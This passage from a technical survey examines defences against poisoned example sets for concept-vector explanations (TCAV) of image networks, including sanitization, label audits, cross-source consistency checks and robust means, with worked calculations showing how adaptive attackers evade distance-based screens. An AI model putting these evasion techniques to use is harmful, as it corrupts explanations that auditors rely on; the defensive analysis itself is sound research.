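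Brown and Kvinge's finding that images from attacked vectors still resemble the concept comes from a small DeepDream test. They altered pictures of striped, honeycombed and scaly textures, using the untargeted attack on the InceptionV1 layer mixed4d. They then produced DeepDream pictures from the vectors at two earlier layers, mixed3b and mixed4b, before and after the attack. The pictures from the attacked vectors differed mainly in their unnatural colours.

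In their main experiment, the same kind of attack on stripes, aimed at the same layer, lowered the zebra score from 0.90 to 0.30 at mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 at mixed4b. A vector can therefore lose most of its measured effect while its picture still shows stripes. Like the turned vector (1, 2), the attacked vector may still have a component along the original direction, and that may be enough to draw stripes.

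The test covered three textures and two layers, and the researchers compared the pictures by eye. The odd colours might serve as a warning sign, but we would need to know how often unaltered sets produce them. For now, a DeepDream picture that looks wrong is a good reason to reject a vector, but a normal-looking picture is only weak evidence in the vector's favour.

### Screening by distance from the centre

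The remaining tests examine the pictures one at a time and discard the suspicious ones before anyone computes the vector. Security researchers call this data sanitization. In the simplest version, the defender computes the mean of each group and removes the points furthest from it, such as the outermost 5 percent. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) points out that such defences assume that altered points lie far from clean ones.

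In a layer with many dimensions, that assumption gives an attacker a great deal of room. Suppose that activations have 512 dimensions and that ordinary points scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The squared distance from the centre is then a sum of 512 terms that average 1, so

ordinary distance ≈ √512 ≈ 22.6

Almost all ordinary points lie between 21 and 24 from the centre, each in its own direction. The attacker takes 20 percent of the points, which is 10 pictures in a set of 50, and places them all 22.6 from the centre in one direction. Each has a normal distance, but together they move the mean:

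shift of the mean = 0.2 × 22.6 ≈ 4.5

Along any single direction, the mean of 50 unaltered points would typically be off by only 0.14. If the original concept vector was at right angles to the shift and the same length, 4.5, the shift would turn it by 45 degrees.

The defender's position is worse than this, because they don't know the original centre and have to measure from the shifted one. The altered points are then only 18.1 away, while the ordinary points are about 23.1 away, so a rule that removes the outermost points would remove genuine pictures first. A defender might notice that ten points are suspiciously close to the centre, but the attacker can scatter them in other directions until their distances match the rest.

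Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which also helps the attacker. The few directions with the most variation determine what counts as a normal distance, so the attacker can move an example's activation that full distance in a direction where ordinary pictures hardly differ.

Measuring distance along a relevant direction works better. One method projects every point onto the line between the concept mean and the non-concept mean, then removes any that land too far from the mean of their own set. In the 45-degree example, the ten altered points lie 12.8 from the concept mean along this line and the ordinary points lie about 3.2 from it on the other side, so the altered points are easy to find. Spectral filtering, a form of robust estimation, searches the data for a direction that separates out the altered points instead of fixing one in advance. An attacker can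 respond by altering more pictures and moving each one less.

### How attackers defeated data sanitization

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five detectors against an attacker who plans for them. Each detector removed a different kind of point: those far from the class mean, those far from it along the line between the class means, those that a first classifier fitted badly, those outside the few directions that explain most of the data, and those far from their five nearest neighbours.

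All the earlier attacks tested failed against these detectors because the attacks had been designed without defences in mind. The new attacks succeeded with only 3 percent altered points added. Despite the defences, they raised the error of a linear spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent and that of a linear film-review classifier from 12 to 29 percent.

The attacks use two ideas. First, the attacker places the altered points close together, so that each has near neighbours and appears normal to a detector that looks for isolated points. Second, the attacker searches for the most harmful points that stay within the detectors' limits. In one version, the attacker first chooses the classifier they want the defender to end up with, then works out which points would produce it. This classifier can fit the altered points well, so discarding badly fitted points doesn't remove them.

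This second version applies directly to concept vectors, because when the analyst trains a linear classifier, whoever chooses the classifier also chooses the vector. In practice, though, an attacker on a concept set can change activations only through pictures, whereas Koh and colleagues mostly worked with features that an attacker could write almost directly, such as word counts. They also gave the attacker full knowledge of the clean data and the training procedure. Their results are therefore a warning about what can happen against a strong adaptive attacker, but they don't show how often it would happen.

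### Comparing with a few verified examples

Newer methods give the defender some information that the attacker doesn't control. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) assume that an expert has checked a small number of training pictures and found some clean and some altered. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Each attack without a visible trigger altered 500 of these pictures. The expert-checked set contained two clean pictures from each class and two altered ones, 22 in all.

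The method first trains a separate network on other data so that pictures of the same kind produce similar outputs. It then compares each unverified picture with the 22 verified ones and averages their labels (1 for altered, 0 for clean), giving much more weight to more similar pictures. If the average is at least 0.5, the method discards the unverified picture. It does not train on the 22 verified pictures themselves, which would be far too few to train a detector.

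On average, the method found at least 480 of the 500 altered pictures in every such setting. The attacks were meant to make a trained classifier mislabel one particular picture. They succeeded in at most 5 percent of trials after cleaning, whereas the strongest attack had succeeded in 95 to 100 percent without a defence. Between 35 and 51 percent of the discarded pictures were clean. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, the method found only 126 of 250 altered pictures, but this still reduced the attack's success from 30 to 10 percent.

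The method depends on altered pictures resembling each other. Token pushing should make them alike, since it moves every concept picture towards the same point, so one or two confirmed cases might well reveal the others. An adaptive attacker could make the altered pictures more varied, though this would probably make the attack less effective. Han and colleagues call this the more fundamental threat to their method but did not test it. They also did not test what happens if the expert wrongly certifies an altered picture as clean, which could well happen because people who inspect such pictures often miss the changes.

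### Auditing labels

Finding wrong labels requires a different comparison, between each label and its picture. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) investigated this with an attack that changes 3 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10 but none of the pictures. A network trained on the altered data behaves almost normally until a faint wave pattern appears in a picture from one class, such as "dog". It then usually gives the attacker's chosen answer, such as "cat".

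One of Dey and Islam's checks finds the 20 pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the picture being checked, and counts how many have a different label. Another, the prototype check, tests whether the picture's activations are closer to the mean of some other class than to the mean of its own. Dey and Islam kept the checks fixed and changed only the network that supplied the activations. They measured the probability that a check gives a changed label a higher suspicion score than a correct one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

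For the dog-to-cat attack, the neighbour check scored 0.546 with activations from the network trained on the changed labels and 0.967 with activations from DINOv2, a public image network that had never seen any of these labels. The first network had learned to treat the mislabelled pictures as members of their false class, so they no longer looked out of place.

A high detection score did not guarantee that removing suspicious pictures would stop the attack. On the same attack, an established method called Confident Learning scored 0.959 and the prototype check 0.951. Dey and Islam then used each method to remove the same number of suspicious pictures and retrained the network. The attack still succeeded 67 percent of the time after Confident Learning and 26 percent after the prototype check. The detection score depends on how a method ranks all the pictures, but only those ranked most suspicious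 are removed.

The prototype check could also be evaded. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose which labels to change with that check in mind, it found only 1.4 percent of the changed labels, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5 percent. Even so, switching to the check the attacker hadn't targeted brought no clear benefit in the retrained networks and made the result slightly worse in one of the two cases.

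### From 50,000 pictures to 50

These experiments used collections about a thousand times larger than a concept set, and their purpose was to protect a classifier's predictions. Some of the results apply to concept sets better than others.

TCAV suits label auditing because the network under study normally hasn't trained on the concept labels and so hasn't adapted to their errors. A concept bottleneck model does train on its concept labels, so an audit of them should use activations from an independent network. An independent network helps less against altered pictures. The pictures that Brown and Kvinge altered for one network also changed the scores of others, so such pictures may mislead a second network too.

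The false alarms in the cleaning experiment look less serious for a set of 50 pictures. The share of clean pictures among those discarded was high mainly because only 1 percent of the collection was altered. The method removed roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of all the clean pictures, which would be less than one picture in a set of 50. Verification, however, takes more work relative to the size of the set, and anyone who has carefully verified 22 of 50 pictures might as well verify the rest. Verified examples make more sense for a shared collection with hundreds of concepts, where a few confirmed cases of tampering could help to screen every set.

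Distance rules transfer poorly to concept example sets. A rule that removes the outermost 5 percent removes two or three pictures from every set of 50, whether or not anything is wrong, and those may be the most valuable ones. If a set of stripes consists mostly of cloth and wallpaper, a striped fish will look like an outlier, and without it the vector represents striped cloth and wallpaper rather than stripes in general. Neighbour checks have the same problem, because a general-purpose image network may place the striped fish near other fish instead of near the other striped pictures.

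Hiding from a detector that looks at the five nearest neighbours is harder in a small set. The attacker needs about six altered pictures close together, which is 12 percent of a set of 50 but a negligible share of a large collection.

The most useful lesson from the label experiments is to judge a screen by its effect on the final result, which for a concept vector is how far the vector still deviates after screening. In the 512-dimensional example, a screen that removes eight of the ten altered pictures leaves two among 42, so the mean is still off by 2/42 × 22.6, or about 1.1. This is much less than the 4.5 before screening, but still several times the ordinary sampling error along that direction.

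None of this helps much against token pushing. The attack moves all the altered activations towards one point, so a screen that discards the outermost pictures may remove the ones the attack changed least. Here a defender needs an outside reference. This could be a set of trusted pictures, or a second example set for the same concept, whose vector should agree with the first set's vector.

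## Consistency: comparing vectors from different example sets

A consistency check compares concept vectors or scores from different example sets, sources, layers or models. For example, an analyst can obtain the vector for "striped" in a second way and see whether the two results agree. Analysts usually compare two vectors at the same layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Across layers or networks, they have to compare scores instead, because the entries of a vector mean something different in each layer and network.

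A consistency check reveals a manipulation only if the manipulation affects the two results differently. If both calculations use the same altered pictures, the results can agree closely and both be wrong.

| Comparison | What changes | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New non-concept sets, same concept set | The contrast pictures | A tampered or flattering contrast, if the new pictures come from elsewhere | Anything done to the concept pictures |
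| Two halves of one concept set | Which concept pictures enter each vector | A few strongly altered pictures that fall mainly in one half | A change common to all the pictures |
| Concept sets from independent sources | All the concept pictures | A change to a whole set, such as token pushing or a shared background | The same change made to both sources |
| Other layers or models | The activations | A change that works at only one layer or in one network | A change that carries over |

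Where the new non-concept pictures come from matters more than how many there are. In the plaster example, the company contrasted plasters with rulers and ink marks. More photographs of rulers and ink marks would give the same low score, while photographs of ordinary lesions would probably raise it.

### Redrawing the non-concept set

Redrawing the random pictures takes the least effort of these comparisons, and researchers have studied it most. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the concept pictures fixed, drew between 10 and 300 random examples, and computed 50 vectors at each size. They measured the vector's variation by adding up the variances of its entries. They prove that the 1/N relation mentioned earlier, where N is the number of random examples, holds under mild conditions, and they found roughly the same pattern for images, census records, film reviews and models that combine images with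 text.

The method used to compute the vector affects how much an analyst gains in practice. For textures such as stripes at one layer of ResNet-50, they fitted these curves to the variance:

- difference of means: 7.24/N + 0.01
- logistic regression: 7.71/N + 0.10
- support vector machine: 3.01/N + 0.49

Going from 10 to 300 random pictures therefore cuts the variance by a factor of about 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine is the default in the original software, so an analyst who uses that default may see disagreement between vectors that more random pictures won't remove.

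Unlike the variance of the vectors, the variance of TCAV scores can stop falling as N grows, because of borderline inputs. If 20 of 100 zebra photographs have a true sensitivity of exactly zero and their signs flip together, the score jumps by 0.2 between draws, however large N is. Averaging the scores from s independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to 1/s. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 random pictures into more and more separate sets.

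They recommend the difference of means, with as many random examples as the budget allows, when the analyst needs a stable vector, such as one for steering a model or removing a bias. For a stable score, such as one for ranking concepts by importance, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs of modest size and averaging the scores.

Schnoor and colleagues dispute the second piece of advice, because smaller sets give noisier vectors and noise pulls the expected score towards 0.5. Suppose that with all the pictures, an input's sensitivity is two standard deviations above zero, so it gets a positive vote in 98 percent of draws. If the analyst splits the pictures among five runs, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √5, the sensitivity is only 0.9 standard deviations above zero, and the vote is positive in 81 percent of runs. Averaging the runs gives a steady score,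 but it is too close to 0.5. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to compute one vector from all the pictures and use the graded votes described earlier. In their model, a graded score tuned to the same average as the multi-run score has about a third less variance. A defender can use both approaches, reporting the score from all the pictures and using the separate runs to see how much the result depends on the draw.

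Like the t-test, neither approach protects against altered concept pictures. With the difference of means, each run computes

vector = (true concept mean + attacker's shift) − (true non-concept mean + sampling error of this run)

Errors from the choice of concept pictures, like the attacker's shift, are the same in every run, so averaging over runs removes only the last term. In the two-number layer, token pushing changed the sensitivity from 4 to −1. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and each run uses 50 random pictures, the sensitivity varies by about 0.2 between runs, and the average over 70 runs varies by only about 0.02. An analyst would report −1, give or take 0.02, when the unaltered pictures would have given 4.

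Likewise, the false scores that Brown and Kvinge measured stayed low across 70 non-concept sets because every run used the same altered pictures of stripes.

### How closely clean vectors should agree

Vectors computed from clean data can have a surprisingly low cosine, so an analyst needs to know what value to expect before treating a low one as suspicious. An example is the two-number layer extended to 512 numbers, where the other 510 carry no information about stripes. Activations scatter around the mean of their set with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the true concept mean lies 4 away from the true non-concept mean. The analyst computes a difference of means from 25 concept and 25 non-concept pictures, then repeats this with new pictures from the same sources.

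The squared length of the true difference is 4² = 16. The mean of 25 pictures has an error variance of 1/25 in each direction, and each vector contains the errors of two means:

expected squared error = 512 × (1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 41

The errors in the two vectors are unrelated, so in 512 dimensions they are almost at right angles to each other. They make both vectors longer but add nothing, on average, to their dot product:

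expected cosine ≈ 16 / (16 + 41) = 0.28

Two vectors for the same concept, computed from unmanipulated example sets, are therefore about 74 degrees apart. Their cosine varies by about 0.04 in either direction by chance. With 500 pictures on each side, the squared error falls to about 2 and the cosine rises to 16/18, or about 0.89, so the same fixed threshold won't work for both sizes.

Sharing the non-concept set makes the agreement look much better. If both vectors use the same 25 random pictures, they contain the same error from those pictures, with an expected squared length of 512/25 ≈ 20.5. This part now adds to the dot product as well:

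expected cosine ≈ (16 + 20.5) / (16 + 41) = 0.64

The rise from 0.28 to 0.64 adds no evidence about stripes, because it comes entirely from counting the same error twice. Two unrelated "concept" sets of random pictures would reach 0.5 the same way.

Reusing the concept set has the same effect. If 50 random pictures are used as a meaningless concept and compared with two separate non-concept sets of 1,000 pictures each, the two resulting vectors have an expected cosine of 0.95, because nearly all of their length comes from the chance error in the 50 shared pictures. A high cosine between runs therefore doesn't show that the concept set is meaningful.

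Nicolson and colleagues seem to have run into this problem in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. They computed vectors for clinical features such as regular and irregular vascular structures. For each feature, the non-concept set contained pictures in which experts had labelled the feature absent, so the regular and irregular versions shared a non-concept set. The vectors for these opposites should have pointed in different directions, but the vector for regular vascular structures was closer to its opposite, with a cosine of 0.11, than to any other concept, where the cosines were zero or negative. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used random pictures as the non-concept set. They suspect the shared set was the cause, and concluded that they could not interpret the scores for these features.

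Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, so the expected cosine depends on the total variance over all directions relative to the squared distance between the means. An analyst can estimate both from the pictures and put them into the same formula. Vectors from a linear classifier don't follow the formula exactly, so an analyst who uses a classifier should estimate the expected cosine by repeatedly drawing sets of the same size from a large trusted collection.

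### Comparing two halves of a concept set

Someone with only 50 pictures of stripes can split them into two sets of 25 and compute a vector from each, using separate non-concept sets. Comparing the two vectors often gives the opposite of the correct result when there are only a few bad pictures, although it seems a natural way to find them.

Suppose an attacker has moved 5 of the 50 pictures by 40 each in the same sideways direction. A random split usually puts two of them in one half and three in the other. Both halves then contain much of the shift, so the expected cosine between their vectors is about 0.43, compared with 0.28 for clean pictures. The cosine falls, to about 0.19, only when all five land in the same half, which happens in about one split in 20. If the attacker had instead moved a single picture by 200, only one half would contain it, and every split would give about 0.19.

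Many different splits are more informative than one, because a few influential pictures make the cosine vary from split to split. Splitting by origin, such as contributor or arrival date, is better still because it puts one contributor's alterations into one half.

A change to all 50 pictures appears in both halves. If token pushing has turned the true difference to (1, 2) without changing the spread, the expected cosine between the halves is 5/(5 + 41), or about 0.11. That is lower than 0.28, but a concept that the network encodes weakly would give the same figure, so the analyst can't tell manipulation from weak encoding. Adding more pictures from the same source doesn't resolve this. Wenkmann and Garreau found that larger concept sets generally give more stable vectors, but warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly.

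### Independent sources and honest disagreement

Comparing concept sets from independent sources is the main defence here against token pushing, because it is the only one of these checks that replaces all the concept pictures. It works well in the idealised layer. With 25 pictures on each side, the expected cosine would be about 0.08 between a clean vector and a token-pushed one, and 0.28 between two clean ones. With 500 pictures, the figures would be about 0.35 and 0.89. Both gaps are far larger than the variation due to chance.

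Real sources differ in more than their sampling errors, however. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from the ADE20k and Pascal collections, and the average cosine of 0.078 reported earlier came from concepts that the network encodes well. For a randomly chosen pair of pictures, one with the concept and one without, the average ADE20k vector ranked the right one higher 92 percent of the time, and the average Pascal vector 88 percent. For five concepts chosen at random, the cosines were:

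| Concept | Cosine between the two vectors |
|---|---|
| Ceiling | 0.267 |
| Box | 0.086 |
| Pole | 0.059 |
| Bag | 0.006 |
| Rock | −0.024 |

A defender who used the 0.28 from the idealised calculation as a threshold would have wrongly flagged five concepts whose example sets had not been manipulated. Sampling error is probably not the main reason. Each of the 32 concepts appears in at least 1 percent of the two collections combined, or about 300 pictures, so most of the vectors should have been computed from far more than 25 examples.

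The choice of collection also changed two other kinds of explanation. One method explains a class by a weighted list of concepts, and its list for "corn field" included dogs with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Another method labels individual neurons, and it gave 60 of the 123 neurons tested very different labels depending on the collection. For example, it labeled one neuron "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using example pictures similar to the network's training data. That should make honest sources more alike, but an attacker can alter such pictures as easily as any others.

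Even the same pictures can give different results if the analyst combines them differently. Schnoor and colleagues computed two reference vectors for each of ten bird attributes. The first was the difference between all pictures with the attribute and all pictures without it. The second took this difference within each species and then averaged over species. An attribute is common in some species and rare in others, so the first vector may partly represent which species are in the set. For some attributes and classes, the share of positive sensitivities differed considerably between the two vectors, even without any manipulation.

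Vectors from unmanipulated example sets can also disagree because the concept appears in different positions in the pictures. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and patterned shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". Vectors from pictures with stripes on the left gave high scores for this class, while the scores for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. Two carefully collected sets of striped pictures could likewise disagree if their photographers framed the subject differently. Flipping pictures at random removes some of this difference. In the melanoma network, it raised the accuracy of the vectors for black borders around the photograph and produced significant scores at more layers.

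Agreement between honest sources can also be misleading when the network entangles two concepts. In one version of Elements, the only red shapes were triangles. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became somewhat similar, and "red" received a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though colour is not part of that class's definition. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. That accuracy doesn't rule out that the network used red as an additional clue, since doing so need not cause mistakes when every red shape is a triangle. Either way, a second independent set of red pictures would probably give the same high score, because the association is in the network and not in either set.

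The sources also have to be actually independent. Broden, for example, combines four older collections, including the Describable Textures Dataset, from which Brown and Kvinge took their striped images. An analyst who compares "striped" from Broden with "striped" from the Describable Textures Dataset may therefore be comparing the same pictures. The vectors would then agree closely even if someone had altered the pictures before either collection distributed them. Checking both sets for duplicate and near-duplicate pictures is an easy precaution.

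### Other layers and other models

Running the same example set through another layer takes little compute, and a manipulation designed for one layer might fail at another. Token pushing often still works, though, because its effect carries over to other layers and, in most cases, to other networks. Agreement across layers is therefore weak evidence that a set is clean. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because clean sets produce it too.

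Nicolson and colleagues call vectors at two layers consistent if adding one at the earlier layer has exactly the same effect as adding the other at the later layer, for every input. They prove that this is possible only if the part of the network between the layers computes a linear function, or a linear function plus a periodic function whose period is the concept vector. Ordinary networks are unlikely to do either. In their experiments, even vectors optimised to match across layers did not match exactly, although ordinary concept vectors matched better than random ones. This may be because vectors at different layers seem to represent different aspects of the concept. DeepDream pictures for the concept "car" showed box-like shapes at earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars at later ones.

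To find out how often this affects the conclusions, the researchers counted the layers at which a concept's TCAV score is above the average score for random pictures:

layer consistency = |2 × (share of layers above the random average − 0.5)|

The result is 1 if the effect has the same direction in all layers and 0 if the layers are evenly split. With eight layers, the result is 0.5 if the effect is reversed in two of them.

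| | Elements | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean layer consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Share of results at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Share of results at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet figures come from 16 concepts and six classes in ResNet-50. If a defender flagged every result in which at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest, about one in seven of these clean results would be flagged.

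High classifier accuracy doesn't prevent such contradictions. In Elements, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer examined, yet the concept "cross" had a positive effect on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative effect at the next. In ResNet-50, stripes seemed to have a positive effect on "tiger" and "leopard" at a late layer, but results at earlier layers suggested that the network was not sensitive to stripes for these classes.

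Two networks can also disagree without any manipulation, because one may rely on stripes to recognise zebras while the other relies on the shape of the head. Comparing networks is therefore most useful when both have an earlier trusted result. If stripes mattered in both networks last year and a newly downloaded set of stripe examples now gives a low score in only one, the new set is worth checking.

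### Choosing a threshold

Because clean vectors can disagree so strongly, a threshold has to take account of both sampling error and ordinary differences between sources. The halves of each set help with the first. Let A and B be the two sources, and compute all the vectors from the same number of pictures, with separate non-concept sets. Then

corrected cosine = cosine between A and B / √(cosine between halves of A × cosine between halves of B)

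Statisticians use the same correction when they compare two unreliable tests. In the idealised layer with 25 pictures per vector, two clean sources give 0.28/√(0.28 × 0.28) = 1, which is correct because their true directions are identical. If token pushing has turned B's vector to (1, 2), the cosine between the sources is about 0.08 and the cosine between B's halves is about 0.11. The corrected cosine is then about 0.45, which corresponds to the true angle of 63 degrees between (4, 0) and (1, 2). The correction becomes unreliable when the cosine between a set's halves is close to zero, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The analyst then needs more pictures before drawing any conclusion.

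To allow for ordinary differences between sources, the analyst can compute the corrected cosine for many other concepts that appear in both sources. If "striped" scores 0.3 and forty other textures score between 0.7 and 0.95, the low score for "striped" needs an explanation. If the other concepts range from 0 to 0.3, as might happen with ADE20k and Pascal, the analyst can't tell an attack from normal variation and should look for a better-matched source. This baseline assumes that most of the concepts are clean, because an attacker who altered every concept in one source would lower the baseline too.

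The number of false alarms also grows with the number of concepts. A threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of clean concepts will flag between one and two of 32 on average. That is acceptable if someone looks at the pictures after an alarm, but not if the explanation is discarded automatically.

A threshold on cosines alone may still let a damaging change through. The sensitivity can change sign once the vector has turned to a right angle with the gradient. In the two-number layer, the gradient (1, −1) is 45 degrees from the vector (4, 0), so the vector has to turn another 45 degrees, which lowers the cosine between the old and new vectors to 0.71. In a layer with hundreds of dimensions, the gradient and the original vector are often much closer to a right angle. If their cosine is 0.2, a turn of less than 12 degrees is enough, and the old and new vectors still have a cosine of 0.98. An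 adaptive attacker who knows the threshold can stay within it and turn the vector in the most harmful direction. The analyst should therefore also compare the scores from the two sources, including their magnitudes, and choose the threshold according to how large a change in the score would alter the decision.

### When two sources disagree

A disagreement doesn't show which source is at fault, or whether either is. Adding pictures from each source is a sensible first step because it reduces sampling error but leaves the systematic difference. When Schnoor and colleagues added pictures for the bird attributes, some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the species-balanced reference. The vectors had become more precise, so the difference between the pooled and balanced directions was easier to see.

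If the difference remains, the difference of means makes it possible to locate. The two vectors can differ because of the concept pictures, the non-concept pictures or both, and the analyst can examine each part separately:

difference between the concept sets = concept mean of A − concept mean of B

This is a relative concept vector that represents whatever distinguishes A's stripes from B's. The analyst can sort a trusted, mixed collection of pictures by it, as Kim and colleagues did with ordinary concept vectors. If pictures of dogs come first, the sets probably differ in content. If the top pictures have nothing visible in common, the files themselves need to be examined more closely. If the cause is innocent, such as position or the mix of species, the analyst can match the sets on it and repeat the comparison.

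A third independent source helps if it clearly agrees with one of the other two. That agreement is not conclusive, because two unaltered collections may share a background that the third lacks, or two collections may have copied the same altered files.

Averaging the two vectors doesn't solve the problem. The average of (4, 0) and (1, 2) is (2.5, 1), which gives a sensitivity of 1.5. The sign is right, but the effect is less than half its true size, and a stronger attack on one source would reverse the sign. Until the analyst knows the cause, it is better to publish both scores and draw no conclusion if they suggest opposite effects. Nicolson and colleagues did this when comparing layers to test whether rulers in the photographs influenced the melanoma network. The influence appeared positive at one layer and negative at another, the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than 1 percent,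 and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

An attacker who can alter only one source can't easily make a false explanation pass this rule, but they can block a true one by making the sources disagree. An inconclusive result might satisfy a company that doesn't want an auditor to conclude that its network relies on plasters. The auditor should therefore keep the disputed files and trace where they came from before dropping the question.

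## Robust estimation: vectors that tolerate a minority of bad examples

An analyst who has one concept set and nothing to compare it with can still change how they compute the vector. In an ordinary mean, each picture pulls on the result in proportion to its distance, so a few extreme activations can dominate. A robust estimator is a procedure whose result changes little when a limited fraction of the data is arbitrary. The analyst uses one in place of each mean and leaves the rest of TCAV as it was:

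w = robust centre(concept) − robust centre(non-concept)

To use robust estimation, the analyst doesn't have to know which pictures someone altered. But the altered pictures must be a minority, and the methods with the best guarantees need far more pictures than a concept set usually contains.

### Contamination and the breakdown point

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes the attacker these methods should withstand. The attacker looks at all the clean examples, then replaces up to a fixed fraction of them with arbitrary points. A contamination fraction of 0.2 allows up to ten replacements in a set of 50. A weaker attacker can only add points and has to choose them without seeing the clean ones.

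The breakdown point of an estimator is the fraction of examples an attacker must corrupt to move the result as far as they like. Altering one example is enough for the ordinary mean, but the attacker must alter half the numbers in a list to do the same to its median.

In the two-number layer, the striped pictures have the mean (4, 0), the random pictures have the mean (0, 0), and the gradient (1, −1) gives a sensitivity of 4. Suppose an attacker replaces ten of the 50 striped pictures with pictures whose activation is (0, 20). Then

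mean = (40 × (4, 0) + 10 × (0, 20)) / 50 = (3.2, 4)

S = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8

Stripes now seem to count against "zebra". The coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each number separately, hardly moves. If the clean activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the median is about (3.7, 0.3) and the sensitivity is 3.4. If the attacker moves the ten pictures out to (0, 2,000), the mean becomes (3.2, 400), but the median does not change.

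Now suppose the attacker alters all 50 pictures so that their activations lie around (0.5, 2). The mean and the median are both (0.5, 2), and both give a sensitivity of −1.5. When a robust vector matches the ordinary one, the set may be clean, or an attacker may have altered every example in it.

The next table compares attacks that all move the ordinary mean from (4, 0) to (4, 4), where the sensitivity is zero.

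| Pictures moved (of 50) | Distance each moves | Sensitivity with the mean | Sensitivity with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 8.3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 26 | 7.7 | 0 | −1.9 |
| 50 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With 26 altered pictures and 24 clean ones, the median is worse than the mean. The altered pictures are the majority, so they largely determine the median, while the clean pictures still pull the mean towards the true value.

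More data reduces sampling error but does not remove the attacker's effect. By altering a fifth of the examples, an attacker can shift the median of one-dimensional data by 0.32 standard deviations, however many examples there are. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no estimator can eliminate this kind of error, because two different clean distributions, each suitably contaminated, can produce exactly the same data.

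### Coordinate-wise medians and trimming

Trimming is a compromise between the mean and the median. For each number in the activation, the analyst sorts the 50 values, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. If they drop ten values from each end in the example with ten pictures at (0, 20), the result is about (3.6, 0.4) and the sensitivity is 3.2. The share dropped from each end must be at least the contamination fraction, which the analyst has to guess.

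Both methods work on one number at a time, and small errors add up over many numbers. Take the 512-dimensional attack on distance screening, in which ten of the 50 pictures lie at the ordinary distance from the centre, about 22.6, but all in one direction. If the direction is spread evenly over the 512 numbers, each altered picture is only 1 standard deviation off in each number, which is unremarkable. The median of each number shifts by 0.32, so

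total shift of the median = 0.32 × √512 ≈ 7.2

The ordinary mean shifts by only 4.5. The median works well only if the attacker puts the whole displacement into one or two numbers, as in the two-number layer. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the worst-case error of the coordinate-wise median grows in proportion to the fraction of bad examples times the square root of the number of dimensions, even with unlimited data.

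The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples. It doesn't depend on how the directions line up with the individual numbers, but the same attack shifts it by about 5.8, also more than the mean. Its breakdown point is one half, which sounds reassuring until one works out the guarantee. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) proves that with B altered examples out of n, the geometric median stays within

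2 × (1 + B / (n − 2B))

times a measure of how widely the clean examples are spread. If that measure is their average distance from their own mean, ten altered pictures out of 50 give a factor of 2.7 and a limit of about 60 in the 512-dimensional layer. The concept vector in that example has a length of 4.5. With 24 altered pictures, the factor is 26.

A high breakdown point protects mainly against extreme values, which also occur without an attacker. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the mean with the geometric median on 19 models. The two agreed closely on 15 of them. On the other four, including two image models from the DINOv3 family, a few extreme activations made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. On three of those four, they also changed its direction, leaving a cosine of 0.29 to 0.72 between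 the two. Trimming and the coordinate-wise median gave essentially the same results as the geometric median. These activations came from individual pieces of an input, whereas a concept set usually has one activation per picture. Even so, any of these robust methods takes little compute and helps guard against accidental outliers.

### Median of means

This method divides the examples into groups, averages each group and takes the coordinate-wise median of the group averages. Averaging first smooths out ordinary variation, but one altered picture contaminates its whole group, and the method works only if fewer than half the groups are contaminated. With ten groups, that guarantees protection against up to four altered pictures, or 8 percent of a set of 50.

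With ten altered pictures at (0, 20) and random groups of five, only about three groups contain no altered picture. A typical group contains one, and its average is

(4 × (4, 0) + (0, 20)) / 5 = (3.2, 4)

This is the corrupted mean the analyst wanted to avoid. Grouping the pictures by contributor works much better. If ten people each supplied five pictures and two of them were dishonest, eight of the ten groups are clean. The median of the ten averages is then about (3.9, 0.1), and the sensitivity is 3.7.

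### Spectral filtering

Efficient methods whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions appeared only around 2016. Until then, as Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017) note in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, most techniques were either too slow to compute or tolerated only a tiny fraction of errors. Their solution, spectral filtering, repeats a short procedure:

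1. Compute the mean of the examples and their variance in every direction.
2. Find the direction with the largest variance.
3. If that variance is no larger than clean data would show, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove the examples that lie furthest out in that direction and start again.

It works because a minority can't move the mean far without stretching the cloud. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples moves the mean by δ in some direction. On average, those examples must lie at least δ/ε away in that direction, so they add at least

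ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

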